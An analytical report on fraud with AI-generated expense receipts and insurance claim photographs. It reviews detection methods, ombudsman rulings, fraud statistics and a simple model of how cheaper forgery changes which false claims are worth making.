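According to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), AI tools can scan receipts for inconsistent lighting, texture or alignment, and for traces left by image generation. ICAEW also advises checking that a receipt has the usual dates, VAT details and store numbers, and being wary if it looks too perfect or its wear is too uniform. Missing VAT details are a useful clue that a receipt was invented, but this check won't catch a real receipt with one altered number, because the VAT details are still there.

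Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, said in November 2025 that AI-generated receipts were still fairly easy to spot and that he had yet to see one that would fool him. But like ERGO's Bieliauskas, he couldn't have counted any fakes that had fooled him, and he was speaking before OpenAI released Images 2.0. His other point, that employers are only in real trouble if they have a culture of approving claims without scrutiny, has held up better.

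*Deep Fakes*, Moynihan's 2026 article for American insurance agents, lists signs to check for in photographs, including distorted lettering, inconsistent shadows, a smooth sheen, very even colours and warped shapes in the background. Distorted lettering was already becoming less useful in March 2025. Shadows and warped shapes are more promising because they depend on the scene, but Milliman's participants did no better than chance with photographs of damaged cars.

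### How prepared fraud teams said they were

In October 2025, ACFE sent a survey to 77,392 members and received 713 usable replies, a response rate of 0.9%. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, produced with SAS, found that 7% of respondents considered their organisation more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent AI-powered fraud.

The question covered AI-powered fraud in general, including deepfake impersonation, so the 7% isn't specific to receipts or photographs. It is also based on members' opinions, and a team that has studied the problem may feel less prepared than one that hasn't. People who worry about AI fraud may also have been more likely to reply. SAS, which sells software to organisations that feel unprepared, quoted the figure in the release for its screening system.

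That release adds that no insurance respondent expressed more than moderate confidence. SAS doesn't say how many insurance respondents there were, so this may or may not mean that insurers felt worse prepared than others. If insurers were as confident as everyone else, a group of 30 would still give that result about 11% of the time (0.93 to the power of 30), and a group of 60 about 1% of the time.

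Only 23% of respondents said their organisations currently used data analysis to monitor travel and entertainment expenses for fraud, and 34% said they used internal text, images or video in their anti-fraud analysis. Most of these organisations therefore had basic improvements to make before they needed a detector for AI images. The share using AI or machine learning in their analysis had risen from 18% in 2024 to 25%, but 83% said limited budgets made new technology harder to adopt.

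### Payments, bookings and receipts from the merchant

When an employee pays with a company card, the expense platform can check the merchant, date and amount on the receipt against the bank's record. It has to allow some difference in the amount, because a $27.33 meal with a $5 tip appears on the card as $32.33, and the charge for a foreign hotel bill depends on the exchange rate. The allowance needs to be large enough that honest employees don't have to explain their tips, but not so large that it hides small alterations.

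A company card also removes much of the motive for inflating a receipt, since the employer pays the card bill instead of reimbursing the employee. Employees can still misrepresent what they bought. A card record normally shows a hotel's name and the total, but not whether the guest paid for dinner or a massage. If an employee claims a private dinner as a client dinner, the receipt will match the card record because the payment and the receipt are both genuine.

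A virtual card is a card number that exists only in software. An employer can issue one for a single supplier, trip or amount, which prevents many private purchases. An employee can't buy a watch with a number that works only at one hotel and only up to $950. The same restriction causes trouble for an honest traveller who has to find another hotel at midnight after a cancelled flight, because the card doesn't work there.

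Card records can't confirm cash purchases, and they confirm purchases on a personal card only if the employee shows the employer a bank statement. That exposes private spending, and the statement also comes from the employee, so it could be forged too. The three loan reviewers in the study by Ren and colleagues rarely gave a valid reason to doubt forged financial documents. Employers can spare most employees the loss of privacy by asking for statements only when a claim is large or suspicious.

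ICAEW says many companies are piloting receipts that merchants send directly to the employer's system, but doesn't name any of the companies. The employee never handles the file, so they can't change the total. The receipt can also list individual items, which a card record lacks, though this can show the employer exactly what someone ate or drank. This approach works only where the merchant takes part. It probably suits airlines and hotel chains better than cafés and taxis, which produce many of the small receipts that people now fake.

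Employers can also compare a receipt with the employee's diary, travel and previous claims, as Esther Phillips of the law firm Tenet Law recommended in ICAEW's article. This would expose the AI-generated receipts for a trip to Bangkok if the employee's diary showed meetings elsewhere. A check of past claims might have found the employee who submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. ICAEW treats totals that repeatedly fall just below a limit as a warning sign, but honest employees with a $50 dinner allowance also have a reason to spend just under $50.

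The table shows three of these checks applied to false claims like those described earlier. The examples assume that the record needed for each check exists, but often it doesn't.

| False claim | Company card record | Receipt sent by the merchant | Travel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant total raised from $27.33 to $87.33 | Catches it | Catches it | Doesn't help |
| A hotel stay that never happened | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
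| Relatives' names deleted from flight tickets | Misses it | Catches it if the receipt lists passengers | Catches it |
| A changed time on a dinner receipt | Catches it if the record includes the time | Catches it | Doesn't help |
| A private dinner presented as a client dinner | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |

A manager who knows the client was on holiday that week could catch the private dinner. Phillips said reviewers need time to think about what they are approving. That is a lot of time to spend on a $32 lunch, which helps explain why so many finance executives in Medius's survey had let a small doubtful claim pass.

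### More photographs, live pictures and inspections

Insurers seldom have a record of damage comparable to the card record of a purchase. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds*, published in January 2026 by the American law firm Debevoise, lists five ways to detect false images: requesting several photographs with an object for scale, using detection software, asking for original files or documents, inspecting the damage by live video, and sending someone in person. Only detection software depends entirely on finding flaws in the image.

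Damage is harder to fake in several photographs taken from different angles and distances because it has to look consistent in all of them. Including an object of known size makes it possible to estimate the size of the damage. A US quarter is about 24 mm across, so if the coin is 60 pixels wide and a dent next to it is 300 pixels wide, the dent is about 12 cm wide. A second photograph should give a similar result. This method works only if the coin and the dent are about the same distance from the camera, and it doesn't show when the dent happened.

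The extra photographs take an honest claimant a few minutes, or much longer if a garage has already towed the car away. Insurers should ask for them in the first request, because a customer who has to send a third set of pictures after a week may reasonably feel accused.

Original files preserve information that messaging services strip out, but the dates recorded in them can still be wrong. An examiner can inspect the ink and paper of a posted original, but post is slow, and an emailed invoice has no paper original.

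If the insurer's app takes the photograph and uploads it immediately, the customer can't submit a picture from the web or edit one first. The insurer can also record the time and place. This is a good defence against added dents and reused photographs, but the photograph can't show whether the damage is old or was caused deliberately. An insurer that accepts only pictures taken in its app would also penalise a family that photographed its flooded kitchen and cleaned it up before using the app, as well as anyone with an old phone or a poor signal.

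In a live video inspection, as Debevoise describes it, the adjuster directs the claimant to pan, zoom and show particular features, so the claimant can't fully prepare. Video can still be faked. Wood, in *Sword of Damocles falls*, recalls the 2024 case in which fraudsters imitated executives of the engineering firm Arup on a video call and tricked an employee into sending US$25 million. A car that the adjuster can ask to see from any side is probably harder to fake than familiar people on a call. The customer also has to get an appointment, which may take days after a large hailstorm.

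Physical inspection provides the best evidence of damage. In *DRN-5751415*, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial companies, describes an example. A driver reported a collision in October 2024, and U K Insurance Limited (UKI) first said it would pay for the total loss of his car based on the damage he described. An engineer then inspected both vehicles, and UKI refused the claim because the damage didn't match the driver's account. Several good photographs might have revealed the mismatch, but an engineer can also measure the height of each dent and look underneath the car.

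Motor insurers can also use police collision reports, dashcam footage, CCTV and black box data, according to MoneySuperMarket, a British price comparison site. A black box records a car's speed, braking, location and the time of day, so its data can contradict a claim for a crash that never happened. It is less useful for deciding whether a real crash caused £600 of damage or £2,000. Only drivers with a telematics policy have a black box, and they have to let the insurer track their driving.

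The voice analysis that Allianz and LV= adopted doesn't depend on the photograph either. Auto Express wrote that it would "supposedly" help determine whether a claim was genuine, but gave no error rate. People who have just crashed a car have good reason to sound nervous, so an insurer shouldn't treat the result as evidence against them without knowing how often the analysis wrongly flags honest callers.

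### Calls to repairers

Calling the business named on an invoice is probably an insurer's cheapest check. The handler can ask whether the business issued the document, what it repaired and how much the customer paid. The handler should look up the phone number independently, because the one on a fake invoice may also be fake. In *Deep Fakes*, Moynihan suggests that insurance agents can help by confirming with customers or contractors that the damage occurred and that the repairs match the claim.

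Doug Townsend of Verisk told Moynihan that home claims offer the greatest opportunity for AI fakes because they usually involve one party and no witnesses. He described customers with a real water leak, which a plumber could confirm without knowing what was in the wardrobe, who used AI to make luxury clothes look wet or mouldy and sometimes added a fake receipt for them.

Calls also fail when the repairer is part of the fraud. According to LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*, Aviva saw more involvement by professionals who inflate repair costs, the value of contents and the amount of work needed. A builder who has agreed to overcharge will confirm the invoice, so only an inspection or a comparison with normal prices is likely to reveal the fraud.

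### Shared databases

A customer who claims for the same damaged car with three insurers may look honest to each. To find such cases, the Insurance Council of Australia is building a national platform with the software company Shift Technology and the data company EXL (*ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection*, 2025). The platform is meant to let insurers share patterns of fraud and coordinate investigations, starting with motor claims. According to Wood's *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers on to the front* (2026), it will also alert investigators to suspicious activity in real time, and the council wants brokers to report suspicions too.

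By May 2026 the rollout was expanding from motor to pet, travel and home contents insurance. Andrew Gill, who leads the council's work on fraud, told a conference in Sydney that organised criminals in Australia were "very organised but not particularly sophisticated". Wood reports that they reused the same vehicles, damage photographs and injury claims with different insurers, and relied on the insurers not talking to each other. According to one claimant's combined records, lightning had struck the same house 41 times.

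Software can find a reused photograph even after someone has resized it. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. A copy usually has almost the same 64 digits as the original. Two random sets of 64 digits would differ in five places or fewer about once in two trillion comparisons. Photographs of bumpers resemble each other, so accidental matches are more common in practice, and a person should look at both pictures.

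Image models weaken checks for reused photographs because they can produce a new picture for every claim. Insurers can still match claims by the car's history, bank account or phone number, so a shared database remains useful even if every photograph in it is unique. It helps much less against someone who adds a false dent only once.

There is little evidence that the Australian effort works. Wood puts the fraud uncovered "last year" at about A$300 million, including A$50 million from the council's work across insurers. But the council had earlier said its members detected A$560 million of opportunistic motor and property fraud in 2023 alone. The two figures probably measure different things, since otherwise detection would have fallen by nearly half. Wood also cites a police operation led by Gill that put 21 people in prison, but that case concerned injury claims. *AI is making fake claims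 easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported that insurers felt their defences had not kept pace.

British insurers also combine data from several sources. Scott Clayton told TechRadar that Zurich UK was the first insurer in the country to bring together records from Companies House (the official company register), the credit reference agency Equifax, industry intelligence and the Insurance Fraud Register. This can reveal, for example, that a repairer and a claimant share an address. The two may be conspiring, or the claimant may have had a genuine crash and gone to a relative for the repair.

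Sharing data can also spread mistakes. Gill said Australia's Privacy Act allows insurers to share information and provides a framework for doing so. ITIJ, a travel insurance trade journal, reports plans for encryption, restricted access and legal oversight of the Australian platform. Those measures limit who sees a record but don't correct errors in it, so customers also need to know about an entry and have a way to correct it.

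### When the claimant is telling the truth

In September 2026, O'Hanlon reported in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked* (2026) that Sarah Durkin was concerned people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI. Durkin is director of investigations at Woodgate & Clark, a British loss adjuster. In *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* (2026), published in November, Durkin also wrote about criminals who fabricate identities and evidence.

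Nobody appears to have published a count of honest claimants whom insurers wrongly suspected of using AI. Insurers' totals for detected fraud can include genuine claims they refused by mistake. But the problem Durkin describes is very plausible, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people gave 12% of genuine receipts a score that counted as fake, and one language model classified 90% of them as fake.

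A correct finding that a photograph was edited doesn't prove fraud. In Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), Shane Riedman, head of the company's anti-fraud business, was concerned that many consumers don't see small edits as crossing a line. That is also a good reason to ask for the original before accusing anyone.

A British case from before convincing image models shows how a wrong decision can harm customers. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3332271* (2022), a couple claimed for a stolen laptop. Their insurer, UKI, refused the claim because metadata suggested that two photographs were taken after it was made. UKI also recorded a fraud marker, which the couple discovered when a lender turned them down for a mortgage.

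The husband said he had taken the photographs months earlier for a repair, and that UKI's date was the day he uploaded them. His phone showed the earlier date. UKI replied that uploading wouldn't change the metadata and that nobody would take such pictures without a reason. The ombudsman said the repair was a reason to take them, and found online discussions by people whose photographs had changed date when they downloaded them from the cloud. A phone's settings can also make the date wrong.

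She didn't find that any of this had happened to the couple's photographs. She decided that the metadata of two photographs was a reasonable basis for investigating further, but a "very narrow basis" for a finding of fraud. UKI had to show that fraud was more likely than not, and it hadn't. She told it to remove the marker from internal and external databases and pay £300. The case was close enough that the service's investigator had first sided with UKI.

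A detector's flag is only one piece of evidence about an image, and usually weaker than a specific date. If only one flag in nine is right, a flag alone falls far short of "more likely than not". An insurer should be able to explain the flag to the customer and, if necessary, to an ombudsman. In ACFE's survey, 82% said the ability to explain or audit generative AI was important to adopting it, but only 6% were completely confident that they could explain how AI models make anti-fraud decisions. Only 18% said their organisations tested their models for bias or unfairness.

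Two other Financial Ombudsman Service decisions concerned inconsistencies in information from customers. In *DRN-5724069*, the insurer Darwin rejected a car claim because it found inconsistencies in the driver's information, and said it didn't believe the incident had happened as he described, if at all. One of the service's investigators sided with Darwin. The decision also states that the service doesn't decide whether there was fraud and only considers whether an insurer has applied its policy fairly. In *DRN-5672565*, an insurer asked a customer to explain inconsistencies in his accommodation invoices. He didn't, and the ombudsman considered it reasonable for the insurer to apply its fraud term and seek its money back.

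Neither decision concerned an AI-generated image, and as of December 2026 there doesn't appear to be a well-known British ruling on an AI-generated claims photograph. Still, it is fairly clear that an insurer should tell the customer exactly what looks wrong, ask for an explanation and the original file, and look for evidence outside the picture. If it finds none and the explanation is credible, it should pay.

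Exaggerated claims are harder to handle because the insurer may owe part of the money. Debevoise says many American property policies allow an insurer to deny the whole claim if the customer deliberately misrepresents something important. But the insurer must prove the customer meant to deceive, and a court may penalise it for acting in bad faith. When the proof isn't definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed part. A customer with £600 of real damage and a suspicious picture showing £2,000 of damage would then get £600.

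English law lets an insurer refuse an entire claim if it proves that the customer deliberately inflated it. In Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling (2016), however, the UK Supreme Court ruled that an insurer couldn't refuse a valid claim because of a lie that made no difference to what it owed. By that reasoning, a policyholder whose £640 camera really was stolen might still be entitled to the £640 even if they used an image model to replace the lost receipt.

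## Whether cheaper forgery has meant more fraud

Image models have made fakes easier to make, but some of the people who now use them would have filled in a fake receipt template in 2023. Most published figures don't distinguish these people from those new to fraud, because they give the share of fakes made with AI, which can rise while the total number of fakes stays the same.

Mason Wilder, research director at ACFE, thinks the tools draw new people into fraud. He said there was "zero barrier for entry", whereas someone using Photoshop five years earlier might have needed technical skill, according to Expert Insights' *Workers Scam Employers With AI-Generated Expense Receipts* (2025). Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* similarly argues that the "competence barrier has eroded", which tempts more people to try. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*,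 98% of insurers surveyed said AI editing tools were fuelling a rise in digital media fraud. That figure reflects insurers' opinions, and Verisk sells a product to counter such fraud.

The other view is that AI has mostly replaced older methods, and that sound controls would have caught both. Ian Pay of ICAEW, who had yet to see an AI receipt that would fool him, said employers should have had proper review systems anyway. By that reasoning, a manager who approves an AI-generated lunch receipt without reading it would also have approved a fake made from a template.

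Wilder's comparison with Photoshop works better for damage photographs than for receipts, because template websites had let people make fake receipts without editing skills for years. Pay's point is about whether employers can stop fakes, not how many people submit them. Both men could be right if more employees submitted fakes and good controls stopped most of those fakes.

### What a lower cost changes

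A simple model shows which claims become worth faking when the cost falls. Suppose a forger claims an amount V with a fake that costs c to make. The chance of detection is d, and a forger who gets caught loses L, for example through dismissal. The fake pays on average if

(1 − d) × V − c − d × L > 0

which is the same as

V > (c + dL) / (1 − d)

The table gives the smallest claim worth faking as the cost of forging it falls from $10 to $0.01, roughly what Wu and colleagues paid for each automated edit. The chances and losses are invented.

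| Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Threshold at $10 a fake | Threshold at $0.01 a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $20 | $10 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $214 | $204 |
| 2% | $100 | $12 | $2 |

The saving lowers the threshold by about $10 in every row. This halves the threshold where almost nobody checks and a caught employee loses $10,000, but cuts it by only 5% where the chance of detection is 2%. Cheaper forgery therefore matters most for small, lightly checked claims.

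The last row shows that a light penalty has much the same effect as light checking. If an employer only asks for the money back and gives a warning, even a 2% chance of detection deters very little fraud. Most of the finance executives in Medius's survey had ignored a small claim they believed was fraudulent, so L may be close to zero for many small claims.

In the first row, though, only claims between $10 and $20, such as a sandwich or a short taxi ride, become newly worthwhile. AppZen's median AI fake, at $32, would already have been worth making at the old cost. If AI has caused a large increase in fake receipts, the saving of $10 probably isn't the main reason.

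If better pictures reduced the chance of detection from 2% to 1%, the threshold in the second row would fall from $204 to about $101, ten times the drop caused by the cheaper fake. But early AI receipts may have been easier to catch than good templates, because they could contain wrong sums or a label from the image model's maker.

The cost of forgery may have fallen further for damage photographs. Suppose editing a convincing dent into a picture used to take $200 worth of somebody's time and now costs almost nothing. With a 2% chance of detection and a $10,000 loss if caught, the smallest false claim worth making would fall from about $408 to $204. Some false claims for scratched phones or cracked windows would become worthwhile, but a false claim for £12,000 was already far above the threshold.

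The model also treats each claim separately. Someone who submits 45 fakes, as one employee in AppZen's data did, has a 60% chance of being caught at least once if each fake carries a 2% risk of detection, but about a 4% chance if each carries a 0.1% risk. Fakes that are easy to make are easy to keep submitting, and an employee whose employer rarely checks has little reason to stop.

The biggest omission is conscience. Most people don't forge receipts even when they would profit, and few of those who do will have calculated a threshold. Typing a request into a chatbot may feel less like forgery than buying a fake from a website, which could bring in new people even if it saves them little money. People may also cheat more readily if they think everyone else does. In Verisk's study, 62% of consumers believed that people often or very often used AI tools to manipulate claim documents.

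### Expense cases in ACFE's reports

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud* reports cover expense fraud by any method, so a switch from templates to AI wouldn't change their totals. *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) covered 1,921 cases investigated between January 2022 and September 2023, of which 248 (12.9%) involved expense reimbursement. In the 2026 edition, 306 of 2,402 cases (12.7%) did. The number of expense cases rose by 23%, but only because the whole sample grew by 25%.

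Neither sample is random. ACFE asks each participating member about one case they investigated, and according to the 2024 edition, some findings about victims probably reflect which kinds of organisation hire ACFE members. Even if both samples were random, the difference between the two percentages would have a margin of error of about 2 points, so the comparison could miss a moderate rise or fall in expense fraud's share.

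The median loss in an expense case fell 28%, from $50,000 to $36,000, but the median for all cases fell by the same proportion, from $145,000 to $104,000, so the drop doesn't point to a rise in small frauds particular to receipts. In the smaller group of expense cases for which ACFE published a fuller breakdown, the 25th percentile rose from $5,000 to $10,000, whereas an influx of small-scale forgers would have lowered it.

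The share of all cases in which the fraudster created false electronic documents also fell, from 31% to 28%, while the share in which the fraudster altered electronic documents stayed at 28%. The median duration of expense schemes was 18 months in both editions.

These results are weak evidence against growth because most of the cases are too early to show it. Only the last six of the 21 months covered by the 2026 edition came after OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator, and a third of all its cases lasted six months or less. If investigators found cases at an even rate, and expense cases lasted about as long as other cases, at most about 9% of expense cases (6/21 × 33%), or fewer than 30, could have begun after the release. Older schemes could have switched to AI in their final months, but that would be substitution rather than growth.

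The pandemic also distorts the comparison. ACFE thinks most of the cases in the 2024 edition occurred at the height of the pandemic, and 53% involved at least one pandemic-related factor, such as remote work or changes in staff. ACFE describes the later fall in losses as a return to the earlier downward trend.

ACFE's sample may never be suitable for detecting the growth the model predicts, because employers seldom hire a fraud examiner over sums as small as $199, the average amount per employee claimed with AI fakes in AppZen's count. Thousands more people could start making small false claims without adding a case to the next edition.

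### Detected fraud at British insurers

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) counts the fraudulent claims its members detect, including many smaller than those ACFE's members usually investigate. ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* reports more than 98,400 cases in 2024, worth £1.16 billion in total. The number of cases rose 12% from the previous year, but their total value rose only 2%. The rise in cases came before GPT-4o could generate images, although fraudsters already had Photoshop and its inpainting tool.

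The figures for 2025 came out on 6 October 2026. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, reported that British insurers detected fewer false claims than the year before, but that their total value rose 14%. The average detected false claim was therefore larger in the first year that image models able to write a convincing receipt were widely available.

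The table uses figures from LBC and Professional Security's *Fraud round-up*. The changes for motor claims are from the ABI's original 2024 figures to the 2025 figures.

| Type of insurance | Cases in 2025 | Change in cases | Value in 2025 | Change in value | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 51,900 | +0.4% | £625m | +8.5% | £12,000 |
| Property | 17,700 | −6.2% | £201m | +3.4% | £11,400 |
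| Travel | 4,500 | +85% | £8.6m | +16% | £1,900 |
| All claims | 93,900 | −2.7% | £1.34bn | +14% | £14,300 |

Small changes in these totals mean little because the ABI revises them. The 14% rise is measured from a 2024 total of £1.18 billion, revised from £1.16 billion, and the 2.7% fall implies that the 2024 case count was also revised, from 98,400 to about 96,500. The ABI had earlier raised its 2023 count from 84,400 cases to 88,100, a larger change than the whole fall in 2025.

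Motor and property claims, where doctored damage photographs should be most useful, account for surprisingly little of the increase. Together with travel, they rose by about £57 million, while the total rose by £160 million. The other £100 million or so must have come from other kinds of insurance, or from revisions to the motor figures. Those other kinds probably include liability, where someone claims compensation for an injury. For example, Ecclesiastical's casualty team detected more than £2 million of fraud in 2025, up 30%, according to Insurance Age, and about half of its cases were slips and trips, where a photograph of a damaged car is no help.

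Travel insurance fits the model best. Detected fraud cases rose by 85% but their total value rose by only 16%, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. If the older kind of fraud stayed at the same level, the roughly 2,100 extra cases averaged less than £600. Travellers claim for lost belongings, hotel bills and medical costs, often with receipts as evidence, and insurers in Britain can't easily check losses that happened abroad.

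Cheap AI-generated receipts would produce that pattern, but so would one large travel insurer starting to screen small claims. The reporting gives no cause for the rise. Even if AI caused all of it, the effect on the industry's total would be barely visible, because travel makes up less than 1% of the value of detected fraud.

### Detection, prices, mergers and household finances

Better detection alone could explain the rise in the ABI's total. If its members caught 40% of fraud by value in 2024 and 46% in 2025, the total would rise by 15% even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Admiral partly credited better detection for its much larger increase. But more investigation doesn't always uncover more fraud, as Ecclesiastical's results for 2025 showed.

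Detected cases may have fallen partly because fakes got better and insurers paid more false claims as genuine. This is the biggest weakness in using the ABI's figures as evidence against a rise in fraud, because they leave out the fakes that insurers missed.

Higher prices increase the value of fraud even if fraudsters don't change what they do. The number of detected motor cases hardly changed in 2025, while their average value rose by about 8%. An 8% rise in the cost of the repairs, replacement cars and injuries in those claims would explain the entire increase. Fraudsters inflating their claims by more, which Aviva says it has seen, would also explain it, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

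For property, total payouts provide a rough check. Deloitte's *UK property insurance claims expected to hit record high for 2025* forecast payouts of £6.1 billion that year, slightly more than in 2024 but up to 50% more than in the years from 2021 to 2023. Detected property fraud rose by 3.4%, so it probably grew at about the same rate as payouts. A comparison with 2022 could make fraud appear to have surged, though much of the increase would come from larger claims of every kind.

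Mergers distort individual insurers' fraud figures more than the industry's total. Aviva's record total for 2025 was its first to include Direct Line. Recamara noted this in *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* but still presented the figures as signs of an industry "under siege". Moving Direct Line's cases to Aviva wouldn't change the ABI's total if it already included them.

Strained household finances could increase fraud with or without forged documents. Aviva said people often cited wider cost pressures to justify exaggerated claims, according to LBC. PYMNTS reported that 51% of Emburse's US respondents had paid overdraft fees, late charges or credit card interest while waiting for expense reimbursement. These employees may feel that their employer owes them something. Emburse sells expense software and recommends faster reimbursement, but the advice is sensible whether or not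 employees use AI.

Fraud that needs no doctored picture can help test for these wider causes. Professional Security reports that insurers detected 24% more cases of application fraud in 2025, in which someone gives false information or hides something to get insurance or pay less for it. Some applicants forge documents, but many simply lie on the form about where they live or who drives the car. Detected application fraud rose while the number of detected claims frauds fell, which suggests that money problems, ghost brokers or closer checks by insurers influenced the 2025 figures more than image models did.

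Much of AI's growing share of fake receipts probably comes from people who would otherwise have used templates, because AI fakes do the same job and many of the same people have a reason to use them. Fraud has probably also grown somewhat among small claims that nobody checks, which would fit AppZen's finding that AI fakes are for lower amounts on average. For British insurance claims, the totals make a very large AI-driven increase in detected fraud unlikely, but a small increase, or a larger one that insurers failed to detect, could easily have occurred without being visible in them.

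### Data that would separate substitution from growth

The most direct method is a random audit, in which an employer or platform would pick receipts whether or not they looked suspicious and confirm each one with the merchant or the bank. Repeating the audit every year would give the yearly number of fakes of all kinds per 1,000 receipts. If AI-generated fakes had only replaced those made from templates, that number would stay the same.

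Such an audit has to be large if fakes are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from one fake in 1,000 to two, an auditor would need about 23,500 receipts from each year. At ten minutes a receipt, checking each year's sample would take nearly 4,000 hours. If 2% of receipts were fake to begin with, about 1,100 from each year would be enough to detect a doubling. A platform could do much of the checking automatically where it has card records, but receipts that can be checked against card records are also the hardest to fake successfully.

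Platforms could also run one current detector, with unchanged settings, on stored receipts from 2023 to 2026. This would remove the effect of software updates, an effect that makes AppZen's published series hard to interpret. Suppose AI fakes from the same customers rose by 50 per 100,000 receipts. If template fakes fell by 50, AI fakes would appear to be replacing them. If template fakes stayed level, forgery would appear to have grown. The detector might still miss more fakes from the newest image models, so an apparent fall in the total would be less trustworthy than a rise.

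AppZen may already hold the most useful evidence, the past claims of the 745 employees who submitted AI fakes. Employees who had submitted template or altered receipts before March 2025 switched methods, while those with years of clean claims are more likely to be new to forgery, unless the software missed their earlier fakes. AppZen would need to exclude recent hires, who have no history to check, but it could publish the proportion in each group without naming anyone.

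An employer could look for growth in fraud without identifying any fakes by comparing claims supported only by a receipt with purchases on company cards, where a false total is much harder to get away with. Suppose that receipt-only claims rose from $40 to $44 per employee a month after March 2025, while similar card purchases rose by 2%. At the card rate, the claims would have reached $40.80. Fraud might explain the other $3.20, but so might a change in the employer's card policy. A similar rise at many employers that hadn't changed their policies would be strong evidence that fraud had grown, and the comparison would include fakes that no detector had caught.

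Insurers could make the same comparison between claims they settle from photographs and similar claims they inspect, if they chose some of the inspections at random. They would also need to know the total number of claims, since more storms or more holidays produce more claims of both kinds. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, publishes figures on how often customers claim and how much insurers pay. These figures could serve as a denominator, although the FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* notes that firms are inconsistent in how they report the share of home claims they accept.
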